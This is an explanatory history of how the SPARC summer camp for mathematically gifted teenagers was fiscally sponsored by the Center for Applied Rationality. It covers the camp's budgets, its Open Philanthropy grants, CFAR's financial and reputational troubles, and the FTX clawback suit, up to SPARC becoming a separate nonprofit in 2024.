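# How SPARC was run within the Center for Applied Rationality and became a separate nonprofit

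## What SPARC and CFAR are, and how they were joined

The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), which began in 2012, is a free summer camp in California for about 30 high school students, most of them unusually good at mathematics. For most of its first twelve years, it was not a separate legal entity. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques in workshops, received SPARC's grants and held its money, while a largely volunteer group ran the camp. The organizers formed a separate corporation in July 2024, according to the tax data in Siviq's *Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition Inc* (2025).

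### The camp

Many of the students have scored highly in national or international mathematics competitions, according to *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* (2016), a write-up by Open Philanthropy. That grantmaker, since renamed Coefficient Giving, became the camp's main documented funder. The organizers wrote on the crowdfunding site Manifund that three of the 2026 students had already been to the International Mathematical Olympiad.

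The first camp lasted eight days, from 6 to 13 August 2012, at the University of California, Berkeley. Later camps lasted close to two weeks in most years up to 2018, according to the dates in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. In his slides, *SPARC*, Paul Christiano (2017), one of the founders, described a camp of 30 students with 30 hours of class over 12 days. That is an average of two and a half hours of class a day, which leaves a lot of time for labs, other activities and discussion.

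Andrew Critch, another founder, set out three teaching objectives while preparing the 2013 camp. Students would get mathematical tools for large decisions, such as judging whether a public policy works or how efficient a charity is. They would learn to notice cognitive biases, which are regular errors in judgment. They would also practice productivity and social skills, including feeling at ease when talking to strangers.

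Evan Chen described the camp from a student's perspective in *Things SPARC*. He attended in 2013 and 2014 and returned as a counselor in 2015. The camp taught technical subjects such as Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, but it also had classes on posture, on working out why one avoids exercise, and on expanding one's comfort zone, for which he learned to climb trees. He estimated that perhaps a quarter of the life skills he used regularly came from the camp. In 2018 he warned that his description had become less accurate, partly because his own views had changed and partly because SPARC had "changed direction substantially" since 2015.

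The interest in soft skills lasted. Yan Zhang, a founder who was the camp's director by 2018, said in *Teaching Today's AI Students To Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders* (Davey, 2018) that mathematically minded students are often weak at social skills and at arguing productively, and that he taught classes on social skills himself. In 2017 the staff made half of all classes optional, and students still filled them.

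### The Center for Applied Rationality

According to *What's going on at CFAR?* by Anna Salamon (2025), who cofounded and directs CFAR, the organization's main activity is its workshop for adults. The workshop is a four-and-a-half-day retreat with about 25 guests and a dozen staff and volunteers. The guests take classes on reasoning techniques and then try them on problems in their own lives.

CFAR grew out of worry about artificial intelligence. Salamon had worked since 2008 at the Singularity Institute, which researched the dangers of advanced AI and was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to a *New York Times* article in Timelines Wiki's chronology, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer most closely associated with the institute, had found that people struggled to think clearly about those dangers, and in 2011 Salamon volunteered to address the problem.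 Salamon herself emphasized community, writing that she took up CFAR at Yudkowsky's suggestion to provide a community in which people working on AI risk would feel less cut off from everyone around them. Most of CFAR's donations between 2012 and 2020 came from donors who cared about AI risk, many of whom gave because CFAR found recruits for MIRI.

CFAR says on its Manifund page that Salamon cofounded the organization in 2011. CFAR's *Mission* gives the year as 2012 and lists the founders as Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Critch. The dates probably differ because the corporation was formed in 2011 but took the name CFAR in 2012. Its articles of incorporation, dated 18 July 2011, call it the Feynman Foundation. For a while the project went by "Rationality Group" or "Rationality Org". The name CFAR became public in May 2012, and the corporation adopted it on 10 July 2012, less than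 four weeks before the first SPARC.

SPARC is therefore about as old as CFAR in its present form. CFAR was itself a start-up in the summer of 2012, and the last of its three short training camps for adults that year ended on 28 July, nine days before the high school students arrived. CFAR now describes itself as the "institutional home" of several projects that serve its mission but are not part of its workshops, which fairly describes what it became for SPARC.

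### Who started SPARC

Davey gave the fullest list of founders, crediting Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Critch, Salamon and Zhang. He wrote his profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology and had given SPARC a grant.

Two of the five, Salamon and Critch, were also founders of CFAR. Zhang's connection to CFAR is less clear. He was a CFAR curriculum consultant by 2016, when Open Philanthropy listed the people who ran the camp, but Critch's notes for the 2013 camp describe him only as a doctoral student in mathematics at MIT. Christiano and Steinhardt were also doctoral students, at Berkeley and Stanford respectively, and the 2016 list gives neither a CFAR post apart from Christiano's role as SPARC's program manager. Even that role could be taken for a CFAR job, since Ford (2014), interviewing Christiano in *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*,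 introduced him as "CFAR - SPARC Program Manager" and as someone who ran the camp with CFAR.

Critch divided the credit differently in his notes for the 2013 camp, which were written much closer to the event. He listed Christiano, Steinhardt and CFAR as the organizers, and put himself and Zhang among the instructors, along with Nisan Stiennon, a Stanford doctoral student who is not on Davey's list. He did not name Salamon, presumably because "CFAR" covered her. In a later biography, Critch described himself as a cofounder of both CFAR and SPARC. These accounts don't really contradict each other, since an instructor who helped design the first camp can reasonably call himself a founder six years later. But unlike the later list of five names, Critch's notes show CFAR, as an organization, sharing the work of running the camp with two people from outside it.

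A third organization, the Singularity Institute, also listed "Run SPARC" among its own projects in *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, a post on the forum LessWrong in June 2012, two months before the first camp. It put the cost at roughly $30,000. In the comments, however, when a reader suggested a mailing list for future camps, someone replied that it would be part of the new CFAR website. Art of Problem Solving, a company that trains students for mathematics competitions, had already announced the camp on 20 April, before CFAR had announced its own name.

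The most likely explanation is that the institute and CFAR had not yet fully separated. Salamon was involved in both, and the same small group could describe a project as the institute's in June and CFAR's in August. This does not establish which of the two charities paid for the first camp.

A former student has written that people around CFAR originally meant SPARC to get mathematics students interested in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend) and effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money), and that the camp's focus broadened later. The student attended long after 2012 and was repeating what others had said, so the claim needs checking against what the organizers wrote at the time.

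This is partly true. The institute's post, part of a series called "How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction", argued that safe AI would need new mathematics and therefore young mathematicians. But it also said that SPARC would have no classes on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. The institute hoped the camp would draw talented people toward "efficient altruism in general". Critch gave a broader reason in *Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) Fundraising*, an undated appeal from around 2015. He wrote that mathematically gifted young people tend to compartmentalize their analytical skills and never gain the confidence to apply them to their own lives or to the world. He too thought the world needed such people to help steer its future, and he pointed to an open letter on AI safety as an example.

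The camp seems to have taught more about AI over time, roughly the reverse of the student's story. Under the proposal for the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant, the camp would emphasize AI and hold two classes specifically on its effects on society. Christiano's slides describe explicit discussion of AI's impacts and ethics as new that year. Davey counted more than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and existential risk at the 2016 and 2017 camps. Zhang insisted to him that the staff did not push students into effective altruism, and Davey wrote that they did not push students into AI careers either. So the founders probably had AI in mind from the start, as a reason for wanting to reach these students, but only later taught much about it.

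### How fiscal sponsorship works

By May 2016, Open Philanthropy had described CFAR as SPARC's fiscal sponsor, meaning a charity that receives and administers money for a project that has no charitable status of its own. In the United States this status is called 501(c)(3), after a section of the tax code, and it lets donors deduct their gifts from their taxable income.

Suppose a donor wants to give $100,000 to a summer camp that is legally just a group of friends. The donor gives the money to a sponsoring charity and states that it is for the camp. The sponsor records the gift, keeps a fee (at 10%, $10,000) and sets aside the other $90,000. Because the donor named a purpose, these are restricted funds, and the sponsor may spend them only on the camp. What happens next depends on which form of sponsorship the two sides chose. *Fiscal Sponsorships*, a 2025 legal guide from Northeastern University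 School of Law, describes the two most common forms.

Under the comprehensive form, which lawyers call Model A, the camp is legally a program of the sponsor, much as a summer school is part of the university that runs it. The camp is not a legal person and cannot sign contracts, so the sponsor signs for the dormitory and the classrooms. Anyone who works on the camp, paid or unpaid, counts as the sponsor's employee or volunteer, and if a bill goes unpaid or a student gets hurt, the claim is against the sponsor. The sponsor also owns the $90,000. The restriction limits how the sponsor may use the money, but the money can still be at risk if the sponsor gets into financial trouble. The sponsor's board makes the final decisions about how the camp is run. In Northeastern's example, a community garden becomes a foundation's "Urban Agriculture Program," and the foundation's board can change the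 program's direction if the foundation dislikes where the gardeners are taking it.

The other common form is the pre-approved grant relationship, or Model C. Here the camp is a separate organization, whether or not it has registered as one. The sponsor receives the donation and passes it on under a grant agreement. The camp then holds the money, makes its own contracts, finds its own staff and is responsible for its own debts. If the camp is unincorporated, its organizers may be personally liable for those debts. The sponsor must still make sure that the money goes to charitable purposes. Some sponsors do this by reimbursing expenses, which is awkward for a camp that has to put down a venue deposit months ahead.

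Sponsors generally charge more for the comprehensive form because it involves more work. Northeastern University School of Law gives the usual range as 10 to 15%, compared with 4 to 9% for the grant form. Some sponsors take their percentage from all revenue and others only from donations, and they may also charge for set-up or card processing.

A sponsor lets a small project raise tax-deductible donations at once, without first setting up a charity. The sponsor also does the bookkeeping and tax filings, and often handles payroll and insurance. A known sponsor may reassure donors. In return, the sponsor gets a fee and a project that furthers its mission, but it can lose its own tax exemption if it supervises badly and the project spends money on something that is not charitable.

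The project's risks come mostly from depending on its sponsor. It may have to wait for the sponsor's approval to spend money, and if the sponsor controls its finances poorly, the project's reputation and funding can suffer along with the sponsor's. Leaving can be difficult, so the guide advises both sides to agree in writing at the outset on the terms of a separation, including a timetable and what happens to the assets.

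### Which form SPARC had

No sponsorship agreement between CFAR and SPARC has been found. Open Philanthropy named two documents as sources for its 2016 write-up, the Future of Life Institute's list of grants and a statement of SPARC's finances, and neither is such an agreement. One may well exist but be unpublished, or the two organizations may not have felt they needed one because they had founders in common.

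The indirect evidence favors the comprehensive form. Open Philanthropy made its grant to CFAR, partly to help pay for a logistics manager, whom it expected to work for CFAR and report to it. Under the grant form, the camp would normally have hired that person itself. Critch gave an email address at CFAR's domain, rationality.org, for anyone who could introduce a donor to SPARC. SPARC had no corporation before 2024, which fits this reading but does not prove it, because a sponsor can also make grants to an unregistered group.

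If the arrangement was of the comprehensive form, then CFAR legally owned SPARC's money, employed any camp staff on payroll, and was responsible for whatever went wrong at the camp, even in years when most of the people running it had no other connection with CFAR. It is not known whether CFAR charged for this, how much it charged if it did, or what the two sides had agreed about unspent money if the camp left.

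## How SPARC was staffed and paid for inside CFAR

SPARC spent $90,942 in 2015, the only year for which its organizers are known to have published an itemized account. More than half, $53,014, paid for rooms and classrooms for the camp and space for a three-day workshop where the instructors prepared. Another $12,000 went to CFAR salaries, $11,965 to travel and $10,832 to food. The remaining $3,131 covered supplies, printing, a rental car and other small expenses. With about 30 students, SPARC spent roughly $3,000 per student. The figures come from SPARC's *Statement of Finances* (2016), which the organizers wrote to support a funding request to Open Philanthropy.

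The organizers had expected to spend $79,350, but the camp cost $11,592 (about 15%) more, and CFAR paid the difference. SPARC had no reserve of its own, so without CFAR the organizers would have had to find another donor after the camp or pay the bills themselves.

In 2015, SPARC's budget paid CFAR $12,000 in salaries for staff to teach at the camp. CFAR put $11,592 back in, so it in effect provided the teachers for about $400, though nobody seems to have planned it that way.

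CFAR probably didn't charge SPARC a percentage fee for sponsoring the camp in 2015 or 2016, unless it took its share before donations reached the camp's budget. Neither the 2015 costs nor the 2016 budget lists such a fee. A typical 10% fee on the expected funding would have been nearly $8,000, far more than the $695 the organizers put under "Other". CFAR may have charged a fee later.

The organizers removed the names of their 2015 donors before the document became public. One donor was probably the Future of Life Institute, which gave SPARC a three-year grant that year and was covering $29,350 of the 2016 costs. If it contributed the same amount in 2015, exactly $50,000 of that year's expected costs remained, which looks like one or more round gifts from other sponsors.

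### A camp run by volunteers

SPARC had no full-time employee when Open Philanthropy looked at it in 2016. Christiano managed the program, and Steinhardt raised money from companies. The camp expected this fundraising to bring in the low tens of thousands of dollars a year. Of the five key people, only Salamon was paid for working on SPARC, and her main job was running CFAR. Open Philanthropy understood that she did not spend much more time on the camp than the volunteers did.

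Critch and Zhang were curriculum consultants at CFAR, but neither was paid for SPARC, even though its budget included $12,000 for CFAR staff who taught at the camp. That money must therefore have gone to Salamon, to CFAR employees outside this core group, or to both. Instructors from outside CFAR were also volunteers, and the organizers expected them to remain so.

This kept the camp cheap, but it took up the time of people who had other work to do. Christiano and Steinhardt were handling the camp's logistics in the middle of their research careers. Open Philanthropy thought several of the people handling logistics did important work elsewhere, and it hoped its money would let them get back to that work.

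### The 2016 budget

To work out what they needed for 2016, the organizers took the whole of their 2015 spending and added $76,000:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Actual spending in 2015 | $90,942 |
| Half the cost of a full-time logistics manager | $47,500 |
| Events for former students | $10,000 |
| Reserve for contingencies | $10,000 |
| More travel help for students who needed it | $3,500 |
| Spending to save staff time or make students happier | $3,000 |
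| Better equipment, mostly audio and video | $2,000 |
| **Total** | **$166,942** |

The organizers rounded this to $167,000 and asked Open Philanthropy for all but the $29,350 from the Future of Life Institute, or a little over $137,000. In May 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $137,000 for that year and $167,000 for 2017, a total of $304,000, so SPARC seems to have received what it asked for.

The new budget started from what the camp had actually spent, so it included the overrun that CFAR had covered the year before. It also increased the share of SPARC's money that went to CFAR's payroll. If the $12,000 for teaching stayed the same, that and the $47,500 for the logistics manager added up to $59,500, more than a third of the total.

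The 2017 figure matches the full budget, with no deduction for the roughly $30,000 that Open Philanthropy expected the Future of Life Institute to give that year as well. SPARC would then have had about $30,000 more than it planned to spend, even before Steinhardt raised anything from companies. This may have been deliberate, since Open Philanthropy wanted the camp to have cash reserves and thought that a grant of this size would let SPARC save its corporate donations.

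The organizers warned that accepting the grant would mean scaling down their existing sources of funds and training a half-time employee whom they probably could not keep if Open Philanthropy stopped funding SPARC. They therefore asked for a commitment of several years. Open Philanthropy committed to two, and believed that a third would make no material difference to their plans. Steinhardt told Open Philanthropy that without the grant SPARC could not pay its half of the manager's cost, and that he would have to spend more time on corporate fundraising, which might fail.

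### The shared logistics manager

The manager was to be a full-time CFAR employee who spent half the year's working time on SPARC. The $47,500 in SPARC's budget covered half the manager's salary and half the cost of things like health insurance, office space and work travel.

Open Philanthropy described the other half as coming from CFAR's general budget, but it ended up paying for that too. In July 2016 it recommended a separate grant of $1,035,000 to CFAR, and the spending plan in Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support* includes another $47,500 in each of two years for the same post. Open Philanthropy was therefore covering the job's full cost of $95,000 a year through two grants. The organizers had thought they could probably still hire someone with only one of the grants, but that it would be harder.

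SPARC's organizers wrote that the manager would spend the rest of the week managing other CFAR programs, especially ones for gifted young people, but the July write-up says CFAR expected the person to support its operations in general. Operations work could easily crowd out organizing the camp, particularly since CFAR was the manager's employer.

Open Philanthropy's main reservation about the SPARC grant was that the new employee would work for CFAR and answer to it. It had doubts about CFAR's ability to manage people and so about how effective the manager could be. It was blunter in July, when it wrote that CFAR's management and operations were ["below the standards that we normally expect"](S4)

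 from grantees, and that it had seen only limited improvement in two years.

CFAR largely agreed. In its public response, *Grant from Open Philanthropy Project*, it promised to replace its "kluge-y systems for accounting" and to streamline SPARC's operations. The targets in CFAR's *Metrics and Milestones* suggest what it could not yet do. Within six months, it wanted to be able to quickly produce financial reports, no more than a month out of date, on basic questions such as how much it had spent in a given category. Within a year, it wanted every employee's responsibilities to be clear to all staff. Both targets were relevant to SPARC because CFAR held the program's money and was about to manage its only dedicated employee.

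Open Philanthropy planned to ask afterwards who had got the job, who was managing that person, whether the management was effective, and how much time the organizers had saved. It never published the answers. No public document names a SPARC logistics manager, and it isn't clear that CFAR ever filled the post as described.

CFAR did hire operations staff in this period. In April 2017 CFAR (2017) announced that Gail Hernandez had joined part-time, mainly for accounting and customer service, and that it could now update its books every month. By July Hernandez had left for OpenAI, and CFAR had replaced her with Adom Hartell, who worked full-time on operations. Hartell's job is the closer match, but in announcing it CFAR mentioned running programs, bookkeeping and customer service, and didn't mention SPARC. CFAR could also have hired someone in 2016, before these newsletters, or divided the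 work among several people.

The funder also wanted more events for former students, and in early 2017 Aaron Lin and Jack Gurev, who had both been students at the camp, organized a winter SPARC. CFAR reported that it had "funded" the event. Since SPARC's budget included $10,000 for such events, the money may well have been SPARC's own, held by CFAR.

Open Philanthropy also wanted SPARC to rely less on its founding volunteers. By 2019 it was doing so, mostly by relying on other volunteers. CFAR (2019) reported that two of that summer's instructors had first been students and then junior counselors, and that several returning junior counselors were helping with the camp year-round.

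### The 2018 renewal and the separate account

Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $560,000 over two years. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, dates the award to January 2018 in its listing *Center for Applied Rationality* (2018). The grant averaged $280,000 a year, nearly twice the first grant's yearly average and about three times what the camp spent in 2015.

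There is no public budget to explain the increase. Open Philanthropy described the camp only briefly and referred readers to its 2016 write-up for its reasons. The grant's stated purpose, "SPARC and related activities", could cover more than the summer camp. The Future of Life Institute's three-year grant was also due to end around then, which would account for about $30,000 a year of the increase.

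Up to 2015, SPARC's budget was part of CFAR's. In their 2016 statement, the organizers wrote that they would probably keep a separate account for SPARC from that year on, inside the same charity. They gave no reason, but a $304,000 grant for one project would have been hard to track in CFAR's general budget while CFAR was still trying to fix its bookkeeping.

CFAR's audited accounts for 2018 show that it tracked SPARC's money separately, whether or not SPARC had its own bank account. Restricted funds for SPARC rose from $82,629 at the start of the year to $542,014 at the end. CFAR's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2018 lists year-end net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) of $2,661,302, so SPARC's money was about a fifth of the total, up from 7% a year earlier.

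SPARC had no reserves in 2016 and about half a year's budget by the end of 2017. The opening balance suggests that the first grant had built up reserves as Open Philanthropy hoped, but it is not good evidence that the camp was saving its corporate donations. The money could also have been left over from an unfilled logistics manager job, since SPARC's half of the cost would have been $95,000 over two years.

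Most of the increase during 2018 must be the new grant. US charities generally record a firm promise of several years' funding as income in the year the donor makes it, so the 2018 accounts probably include the whole $560,000 even if some of it arrived later. If CFAR did record the grant in full, SPARC used at least about $100,600 of restricted money in 2018, and more if it received other restricted gifts that year. That minimum is close to what the camp cost in 2015 and well below the $167,000 budget that included the manager.

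One line of the audited accounts lists SPARC funds as "without donor restrictions", meaning the charity could spend them on anything. This looks like a labelling error, because Open Philanthropy gave the money specifically for SPARC and it appears as restricted elsewhere in the same accounts. The error matters mostly because the restriction was SPARC's main protection. Even a separate account inside CFAR still belonged to CFAR.

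### Whether SPARC was a CFAR program

In a footnote to an informal overview of its finances at the end of 2019, CFAR (2019) wrote that SPARC, LessWrong and ESPR (the European camp modelled on SPARC) were "legally housed within CFAR" but "independently funded and managed". CFAR left all three out of its figures. The auditor instead wrote that CFAR "holds" the camp, which makes it sound as if CFAR owned SPARC.

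Leaving them out made a large difference. CFAR put its 2018 revenue at about $2.2 million, while its tax return for that year, which had to cover the whole legal entity, showed $3.86 million. SPARC's $560,000 would explain about a third of the gap. The other two projects probably explain much of the rest, along with differences in when CFAR counted grants in each document. CFAR was writing for potential donors, so it had an obvious reason to exclude money it could not use for its workshops. But it also left out the camp's costs, which would have been strange if it had thought of SPARC as simply one of its programs.

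CFAR had not always distinguished SPARC so clearly from its own programs. It counted the winter SPARC among the eight workshops it had run in early 2017, and that July it listed the summer camp among the "special workshops" it was planning. In December, the *CFAR 2017 Retrospective* said that CFAR had "helped run" SPARC every year since 2012. CFAR's *May Newsletter* of 2018 said that CFAR was "lending support and manpower to the project", and much later CFAR listed the camp under its *Sponsored Projects*. SPARC's organizers were no more consistent. In their 2016 statement, they called EuroSPARC, as ESPR was then known, a "separate CFAR program", and referred to "other" youth programs that CFAR might run, as if SPARC were one too.

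SPARC's organizers drew up their own budget, raised money from companies and made their own case to Open Philanthropy, whose program officer, Nick Beckstead, spoke to SPARC's staff about the program and its finances. But three of the five people who ran the camp in 2016 also had positions at CFAR, so "independently managed" would have been a generous description then. The phrase fits 2019 better, when former students had taken on more of the work.

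CFAR also continued to supply some of the teaching. The 2017 retrospective divides SPARC's classes roughly into a mathematical group and a group resembling CFAR's material, and CFAR's instructors were an obvious choice to teach the second. Before the 2019 camp, CFAR announced that it would send "a few staff members" to join the instructors. This was a much smaller role than running the camp, but it meant SPARC depended on CFAR for teachers as well as bookkeeping.

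Assuming the sponsorship was comprehensive, SPARC was legally a CFAR program, but it became steadily less of one in practice. Until 2015 it is fair to call it a joint effort, with a shared budget and CFAR covering the losses. From 2016 it was closer to a separate project that used CFAR's legal status, kept its money there and borrowed some of its staff. But the organizers' independence depended on custom and on CFAR's willingness to leave them alone. CFAR's board, which had three members in the spring of 2017, would have had final authority over the camp.

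## How CFAR's changes of fortune reached the camp

A sponsor's troubles can reach a project through shared cash, staff, reputation or legal liability. A sponsor that runs short of cash may pay the project's bills late or spend some of the project's money. Employees who help the project may leave. Parents and donors may hear something bad about the sponsor and not realize, or not care, that other people run the camp. If SPARC had comprehensive sponsorship, as seems likely, CFAR owned SPARC's money, so a lawsuit against CFAR could have put that money at risk.

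CFAR had problems of all four kinds between 2018 and 2024. SPARC's organizers say that the camp has nonetheless run every year since 2012.

### The 2018 allegations and the 2019 shortfall

In September 2018, three blog posts described abuse by a man who had attended and helped at several CFAR events. CFAR considered the allegations credible and the next year published an account of its own mistakes. One of the man's former partners had complained in January 2018 to a panel that CFAR had set up to decide who could come to its events. The panel's report left out the alleged abuse and advised against banning him, and CFAR's leaders followed the advice.

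The incident most relevant to SPARC happened in 2017 at ESPR, its European sister camp. CFAR had let the man help there, although many of its staff already found him manipulative. He invited a student, who was a minor, to leave the camp early and join him at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert. Several staff members stepped in, but by then the student had decided not to go. CFAR later told ESPR's students and their parents about the allegations, and said it did not believe any student had been harmed.

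CFAR's list of the programs where the man had been a participant, volunteer or contractor does not include SPARC. CFAR also didn't mention contacting SPARC's families. But the two camps had similar teaching and the same legal parent, so a family that read about one might well have worried about the other. No public figures show whether SPARC lost applicants or donors. CFAR said that after the 2017 incident it made sure not to invite the man to any more youth programs, and it later reformed its rules on hiring, admissions and conduct. It did not say whether the new rules covered SPARC's volunteers.

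The legal risk to SPARC was more direct than the risk to its reputation. If a student had come to harm at ESPR, the family could have sued CFAR, which also held SPARC's money.

CFAR skipped its usual fundraiser that year because of the controversy, which left it short of money in 2019. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists a $150,000 grant for CFAR to spend as it liked. The fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future, later recommended a second $150,000 grant, which an anonymous donor paid.

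CFAR reported a deficit of $604,681 for 2019, according to tax data compiled by the news organization ProPublica. This probably makes the year look worse than it was, since some of the money CFAR spent in 2019, including SPARC's, had already counted as income in 2018. If the camp spent $167,000 in 2019, as in its earlier budget, and received no new donations, it would account for more than a quarter of the deficit. In the overview that left SPARC out, CFAR was much closer to breaking even, having taken in about $1.5 million by the start of December and spent about $1.4 million by the start of November.

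ESPR left that same year. CFAR (2019) announced that it had "spun off" the camp into an independent organization under Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Oxford who had helped start the Czech effective altruism community. CFAR sent one person to help with the handover, and Kulveit ran that summer's camp without CFAR. Yet CFAR still counted ESPR among the projects inside its legal entity in its financial overview at the end of 2019. The new organization may at first have been independent in management only, or CFAR may not have finished the paperwork. Either way, CFAR was willing to give up a youth camp five years before SPARC left.

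### The loss of general support

Open Philanthropy had been giving CFAR about $500,000 a year, which CFAR could spend on any part of its work. By December 2019, Open Philanthropy had decided to end this general support. It recommended an exit grant of $375,000 for 2020, a last, partial payment to give CFAR time to find other funders.

Open Philanthropy lists seven grants to CFAR. One, of $340,000, was for ESPR. The other six were for CFAR's general work or for SPARC:

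| Year | General support for CFAR | SPARC |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,035,000 | $304,000 |
| 2018 | $1,000,000 | $560,000 |
| 2020 | $375,000 | none |
| 2022 | none | $700,000 |

At the end of 2019, CFAR had about $1.4 million, of which $650,000 was cash. Another $575,000 was grants it expected to receive, and MIRI owed it roughly $215,000 for workshops they had run together. CFAR expected to spend $115,000 a month, so the money would last about a year, and it preferred to keep enough for 18 months. It warned that without new funders it would have to make major cuts.

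This was when SPARC's cash was most at risk. The camp's balance at the end of 2018 had been nearly as large as all the cash CFAR now had for itself. An organization in that position could be tempted to borrow from the camp, but there is no evidence that CFAR did. CFAR left SPARC's finances out of its calculation, although including them could have made its position look several months better. This suggests it wasn't counting on the camp's money, at least in its plans.

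Cuts to CFAR's own budget could still hurt SPARC. CFAR apparently charged the camp no fee in its early years, so it was paying for much of SPARC's bookkeeping and administration from its general funds. If CFAR had cut its office staff in 2020, SPARC would have had to pay for this work, find volunteers for it or put up with worse service.

By the end of 2019, CFAR already had considerably fewer staff than in 2017 and 2018. Of the 13 long-term employees who had left since CFAR began, five gave burnout as a substantial reason. Those who remained spent about a third of their workdays at workshops, so a two-week summer camp was a lot to ask of them. Fortunately for SPARC, its former students had by then begun to take over the teaching and organizing.

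CFAR's income eventually recovered, and it reported surpluses of $356,364 in 2020 and roughly $850,000 in 2021. But these totals include LessWrong and the other projects inside CFAR, so it is hard to tell from them how much CFAR had for its own workshops.

### The pandemic and the 2022 grant

CFAR stopped holding large events in 2020 because of the pandemic. Its program income rose that year to $483,937, probably in part because MIRI paid for workshops held earlier, then fell to $25,640 in 2021. Timothy Telleen-Lawton, who had been executive director since 2018, earned $21,194 from CFAR in 2021 and does not appear in the next year's return.

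The workshops stayed rare partly because of the pandemic and partly because Salamon hesitated to resume them. She has written that in 2020 she came to think CFAR's staff had tried too hard to change their guests and had not listened to them enough, and that she wanted to be sure this could be different before starting again.

The organizers say SPARC has run without a break, but they don't specify whether the 2020 and 2021 camps met in person. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, reproduces part of SPARC's website from 2021, which described a camp of around two weeks in Northern California, "typically in late July and early August." That describes a normal year, and the organizers may not have updated it. A residential camp for teenagers would have been very difficult to hold in California in July 2020, so an online program is the best guess for that year. The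 2021 camp could plausibly have been online or in person.

It is also unclear who paid for the camps. Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant was for two years, and it lists no other SPARC grant to CFAR until August 2022, when that summer's camp was probably over or nearly so. SPARC most likely drew on its reserve. At $167,000 a year, the $542,014 it had at the end of 2018 would have paid for three camps and left about $41,000. If the pandemic camps were online, they would have cost much less, and the money could have lasted through 2022. SPARC may also have had other donors. If it did use the reserve, the camp got through CFAR's worst years partly on money that CFAR was holding for it, which is a point in favor of both the restriction and CFAR's handling of it.

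The August 2022 grant was for $700,000 over two years, a quarter more per year than the previous one. Open Philanthropy wrote that SPARC could encourage students to pursue projects and ideas related to effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the distant future should be a moral priority. It made the grant to CFAR, two years after giving CFAR an exit grant.

Part of the explanation may be a 2020 survey in which Open Philanthropy asked people doing work it valued, such as AI safety research, what had helped them get there. Open Philanthropy then weighted their answers by how much impact it expected each person to have, and compared the result with what each organization had cost. *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a late 2024 fundraising appeal by Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, includes a table of the estimates for five organizations. SPARC came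 first, at $9 per "impact point", and CFAR came last, at $273, or about 30 times as much.

The comparison is biased in SPARC's favor because it counts volunteers' time as free. The table is also incomplete, since Open Philanthropy chose organizations partly by whether it could easily get their budgets. The survey cannot explain why Open Philanthropy stopped supporting CFAR, because it had decided to do so by the end of 2019. But the survey helps explain why Open Philanthropy was happy to return to SPARC. The camp had its own budget and record, so a funder could lose interest in CFAR and still want to support SPARC.

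### Lightcone and the larger balance sheet

CFAR's total assets grew from $4.4 million at the end of 2021 to $26.1 million a year later. The growth came from Lightcone, which was also a sponsored project of CFAR, rather than from a recovery in CFAR's own work. Lightcone had bought the Rose Garden Inn, a hotel in Berkeley, and was turning it into the event venue now called Lighthaven. Lightcone Infrastructure gives the price as $16.5 million, about three-quarters of the increase. Renovation cost about $6 million more.

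Most of this came with debt. CFAR's liabilities rose from about $1.2 million to $21.4 million, so its net assets grew by only about $1.5 million, to $4.7 million.

Lightcone also accounted for about 90% of CFAR's program costs in 2022. In its return for that year, CFAR reported $8,968,694 for research activities, under the heading "Lightcone project", and $957,491 for its main workshops and research. CFAR did not name SPARC in either description, or in those for 2021. The camp's costs were presumably in the smaller category, and a full-sized camp would have made up a large part of it.

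By the end of 2022, SPARC was a small project inside a charity whose money, staff and debts belonged mostly to another project. The organizers had not chosen this and probably had no say in it. If Lighthaven had failed to pay its mortgage, the lender would first have sought repayment by selling the property, but CFAR might have had to deal with any debt the sale didn't cover.

### The FTX suit

The more serious problem came from Lightcone's donors. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt in November 2022 after its executives misused customers' money. Earlier that year, its charitable arm had given Lightcone about $4 million. FTX had also paid a deposit of about $1 million on a property.

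On 13 May 2024 the FTX estate, which was collecting money for the company's creditors, sued to get this money back. The docket in PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) lists the defendants as CFAR, Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc., Lightcone Rose Garden LLC and the FTX Foundation. The main claim was for "fraudulent transfer". Under US bankruptcy law, an estate can recover some of the payments, including gifts, that a company made in the two years before it failed, if the company was insolvent or was trying to cheat its creditors. A charity can lose such a case without having done anything dishonest, because the fraud is the payer's.

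Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, replied publicly that nearly all of the roughly $4 million had been spent, before anyone knew about the fraud, on the work FTX wanted to support. He said Lightcone had never owned the deposit, which the escrow company still held, and had tried to help the estate recover it. Lightcone had offered to settle for about $700,000, most of what it had left, and the estate had refused without a counteroffer. He also acknowledged that he had ignored some of the estate's messages in 2023 on the advice of lawyers, and said he had come to think that ignoring them was a mistake.

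Habryka added that FTX had addressed its communications to CFAR and had not distinguished between CFAR and the projects inside it. The corporation called Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. had never done anything, and its bank account held $50. So if the estate won, CFAR was the defendant that would have to pay. A judgment for the full $5 million would have exceeded CFAR's net assets, which were $4.4 million at the end of 2023 and included property and restricted gifts that CFAR could not easily have spent.

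If CFAR had lost while still holding $350,000 from the 2022 grant for the next camp, it could not simply have handed that money over, because Open Philanthropy had given it for SPARC. Courts often protect restricted gifts from a charity's general creditors, but the charity may have to prove that the donor imposed the restriction and that it can still identify the money. A clear grant letter and a separate bank account would have helped SPARC, but a labelling error like the one in CFAR's 2018 audit would have helped the creditors.

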